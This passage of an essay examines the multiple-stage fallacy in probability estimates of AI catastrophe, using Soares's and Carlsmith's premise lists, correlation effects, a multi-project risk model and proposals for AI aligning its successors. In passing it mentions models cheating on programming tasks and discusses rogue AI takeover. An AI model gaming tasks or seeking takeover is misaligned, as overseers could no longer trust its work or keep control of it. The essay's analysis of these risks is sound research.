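| Third | 85% | 41% | 22% |
| Fourth | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| Fifth | 95% | 35% | 8% |

A forecaster who treats the treaty as one requirement and gives it a 35% chance gets the same answer as one who correctly splits it into five requirements. But a forecaster who gives each of the five a 60% chance lowers the treaty's chance to 7.8%, and lowers the whole plan's chance by the same proportion.

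The other two problems can appear in the same example. A forecaster who takes the earlier approvals into account but never gives any government more than an 80% chance of approving gets 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or 25%. If the treaty needs only four of the five approvals, its chance of taking effect is 44%, so even the correct probability that all five approve is too low an estimate (own calculation).

*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between an AI pessimist and a sceptic, applies the objection to arguments for ruin. The pessimist says that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people cannot handle them all on the first try. The sceptic answers that anyone can make a safe outcome look unlikely in this way. If the true chance of a safe outcome is 90%, and it depends on 24 independent parts, each part must have a 99.6% chance of going well.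 Someone who cautiously gives each part 95% will estimate the chance of a safe outcome at only 29%. One could have argued in the same way that image generators would fail because they would have to learn hands, birds and good composition separately, but they work.

A reader replied that the chain rule still works if people apply it properly, and that what they learn from the earlier stages can also lower their estimates for later ones. If a team fixes three problems only after each one has appeared, that record lowers the probability that it will prevent a fourth. So probabilities may rise or fall along a list, depending on what kind of success the earlier items describe.

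### Soares's reply on correlation

Some items on Soares's list fail the same tests. One forum writer thought a workable strategy for using AGI was more than 95% likely if everything else went well, and that some alignment researchers already had influence over AI development. Items like these make the list longer without making survival much less likely.

Soares had anticipated the objection that he was multiplying related probabilities as if they were independent. He agreed that the items shared a common cause, humanity's competence, so the chance of survival was higher than the product of the individual probabilities. He said his estimate could never fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, however many items he added.

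Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each of the 16 items has a 99% chance of going right, and a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case each has a 60% chance. The chance that all 16 go right is then 8.5%, about 110 times the 0.08% found by multiplying the average chances. Adding 16 similar items would lower the 8.5% only to 7.2%, but would lower the 0.08% to 0.00006% (own calculation). With this much correlation, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the case in which humanity is competent, and the list contributes little to the estimate.

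The dispute is then mostly about that 10%. Soares's main evidence was the American response to COVID-19. He said the federal government had banned private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought. He doubted that a serious AI accident would make the world wiser, since the pandemic had not. A critic replied that the Department of Defense would probably deal with threats from AGI, and that the government had shown more skill in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. The pandemic response and the export restrictions are single examples, and neither is much evidence of how governments would treat a danger that is hard to see until late.

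Soares also accepted that some items on his list could replace others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make careful management or international coordination unnecessary. He also allowed for routes to survival outside the list that avoid the alignment problem altogether, such as copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI, but he thought they were unlikely to succeed.

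It also assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A reader objected that this is a separate premise and needs its own probability. The reply was that human thinking is far from the limit, as AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 when it surpassed 2,500 years of human skill at Go after about three days of practice. That is good evidence that machines can overtake people quickly in a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice, but weaker evidence about a conflict in the physical world, where an AI would start with few resources and could not practise.

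### The assumption behind many routes to ruin

A long list of ways to fail can be as misleading as a long list of requirements. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, observed that many of Soares's routes to catastrophe depend on the assumption that alignment is hard. Byrnes agrees that it is hard, but thinks this shared assumption makes the argument less disjunctive than it looks. He later noticed that he had made the same assumption in an essay of his own about defending the world against rogue AI.

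Suppose there are ten ways AI could cause catastrophe. If alignment is hard, each has an independent 50% chance of happening, and if it is easy, none of them can happen. With a 60% chance that alignment is hard, each has a 30% chance overall. Treating the ten as independent would give a 97% risk of catastrophe, but they all depend on alignment being hard, so the risk is 59.9% (own calculation). Adding more ways cannot raise the risk above 60% unless some of them can happen even when alignment is easy.

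In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares argued that humanity was incompetent enough to fail even if alignment was not especially hard. His case therefore depends less on the difficulty of alignment and more on his judgement of humanity's competence.

The reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also inflate the total risk estimated from a list of routes to catastrophe. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes leads to a large overestimate of the total. If there are ten routes that cannot occur together, each with a 1% chance, the total risk is 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, because anything lower sounds overconfident, gets 50% (own calculation). In practice, people seldom add up the probabilities, and instead say that the case is disjunctive and leave the listener to assume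 that the total must be large.

### One project and many projects

The forum writer who questioned Soares's items proposed using both forms at once. For the first AGI project to cause a catastrophe, four things must happen. The writer gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones:

- The system pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned (35%).
- Its developers fail to align it (25%).
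- It gains access to resources in the outside world (75%).
- It is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, alone or with other AI systems (80%).

These multiply to 5.25%. A more pessimistic set of figures, 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, gives 45%, so even with those the writer thought humanity would more likely than not survive the first project. But there will probably be many projects, and humanity has to survive all of them. The writer put the total risk at about 25%.

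A constant, independent risk of 5.25% per project would reach 24% after five projects and 93% after fifty. For the total to be about 25% over a long series, the risk has to fall quickly or the outcomes have to be closely related. If each project carried four fifths of the risk of the one before, the total would level off at 23% (own calculation). The writer expected the risk to fall because developers would gain experience, aligned AI systems would help them, and people would get better at monitoring. The writer also called the outcomes highly correlated. The 25% is therefore a judgement about how fast the risk falls, and it cannot be calculated from the four probabilities for the first project.

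On these figures, about four fifths of the risk comes after the first project. The writer therefore recommended alignment methods that keep working as systems become more capable, and limits on who can build AGI, since later developers may be less careful. The conclusion would be different if the first AGI could prevent anyone else from building another, because there would then be only one project to worry about, as the writer had previously assumed.

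### AI systems that align their successors

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, attributes to Yudkowsky a probability of AI takeover above 98%. The reply calls takeover plausible but argues that the book's reasons are compatible with any probability between 10% and 90%.

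The disagreement is partly about whether AI can substitute for human alignment work. The book argues that AI systems will meet situations unlike any in their training, and that most of what they might then do is incompatible with human survival. The reply suggests that developers may not have to prepare for those situations themselves. They could train AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a person a year, then ask them to build a slightly more capable system that people can trust with two-year projects, and so on. Each generation would only have to align the next. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher, working at ten times human speed, might do more alignment research in months than people have done so far.

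If this works, people no longer have to foresee every lethal problem, as Soares's list requires. But every generation has to pass its aims on correctly. If each of ten generations has a 95% chance of doing so, given that the earlier ones did, all ten succeed 60% of the time. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each generation, all ten succeed 90% of the time (own calculation). The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether alignment becomes easier as the systems doing the work improve, or harder as the systems they must align become more capable.

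Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the proposal to have AI solve alignment. They argued that such an AI would have to exceed the best human scientists, and that nobody could trust it before alignment was solved. Supporters of the proposal dispute how capable the first system must be. One critic said that the proposal's first step already assumes a solution, and pointed out that models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Cheating on code is fairly easy to check for, but mistakes in alignment research might go unnoticed. If the critic is right, the proposal is not a real substitute for human alignment work, because it fails in the same scenarios.

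### A checklist for any such argument

Carlsmith recognised most of these dangers. He warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises coming true, that adding premises tends to lower the final estimate, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. But he also noted that some outcomes do require many things, and that using fewer premises can hide how many.

Four questions help to test an argument of this kind. The first three concern errors that usually make the listed outcome seem too unlikely, and the fourth concerns an error that makes it seem too likely. Errors of the first three kinds therefore usually lower the estimated risk of catastrophe if the list describes catastrophe, as Carlsmith's does, and raise it if the list describes survival, as Soares's does. The fourth error has the reverse effect in each case.

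1. Is each item necessary? People might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, for example, so Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives is not strictly required. An item that is almost certain once the others are true may be necessary, but it should hardly change the answer.
2. Does each probability assume that all the earlier items came true? A forecaster who thought those items unlikely should ask what view of the world would have predicted them, and give that view more weight before judging the next item.
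3. Could anything take an item's place? Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, such as the accidental release of a system that nobody wanted to deploy. On Soares's list, a strong technical solution might replace good management.
4. Is the list complete, so that the outcome follows if every item is true? Carlsmith's sixth premise closes the gap between losing power and losing most of the value of the future. Soares's list does not guarantee survival, because people could still misuse an AI that does what they ask. Anyone who turns his list into a full estimate of survival must therefore multiply by the chance of avoiding that as well.
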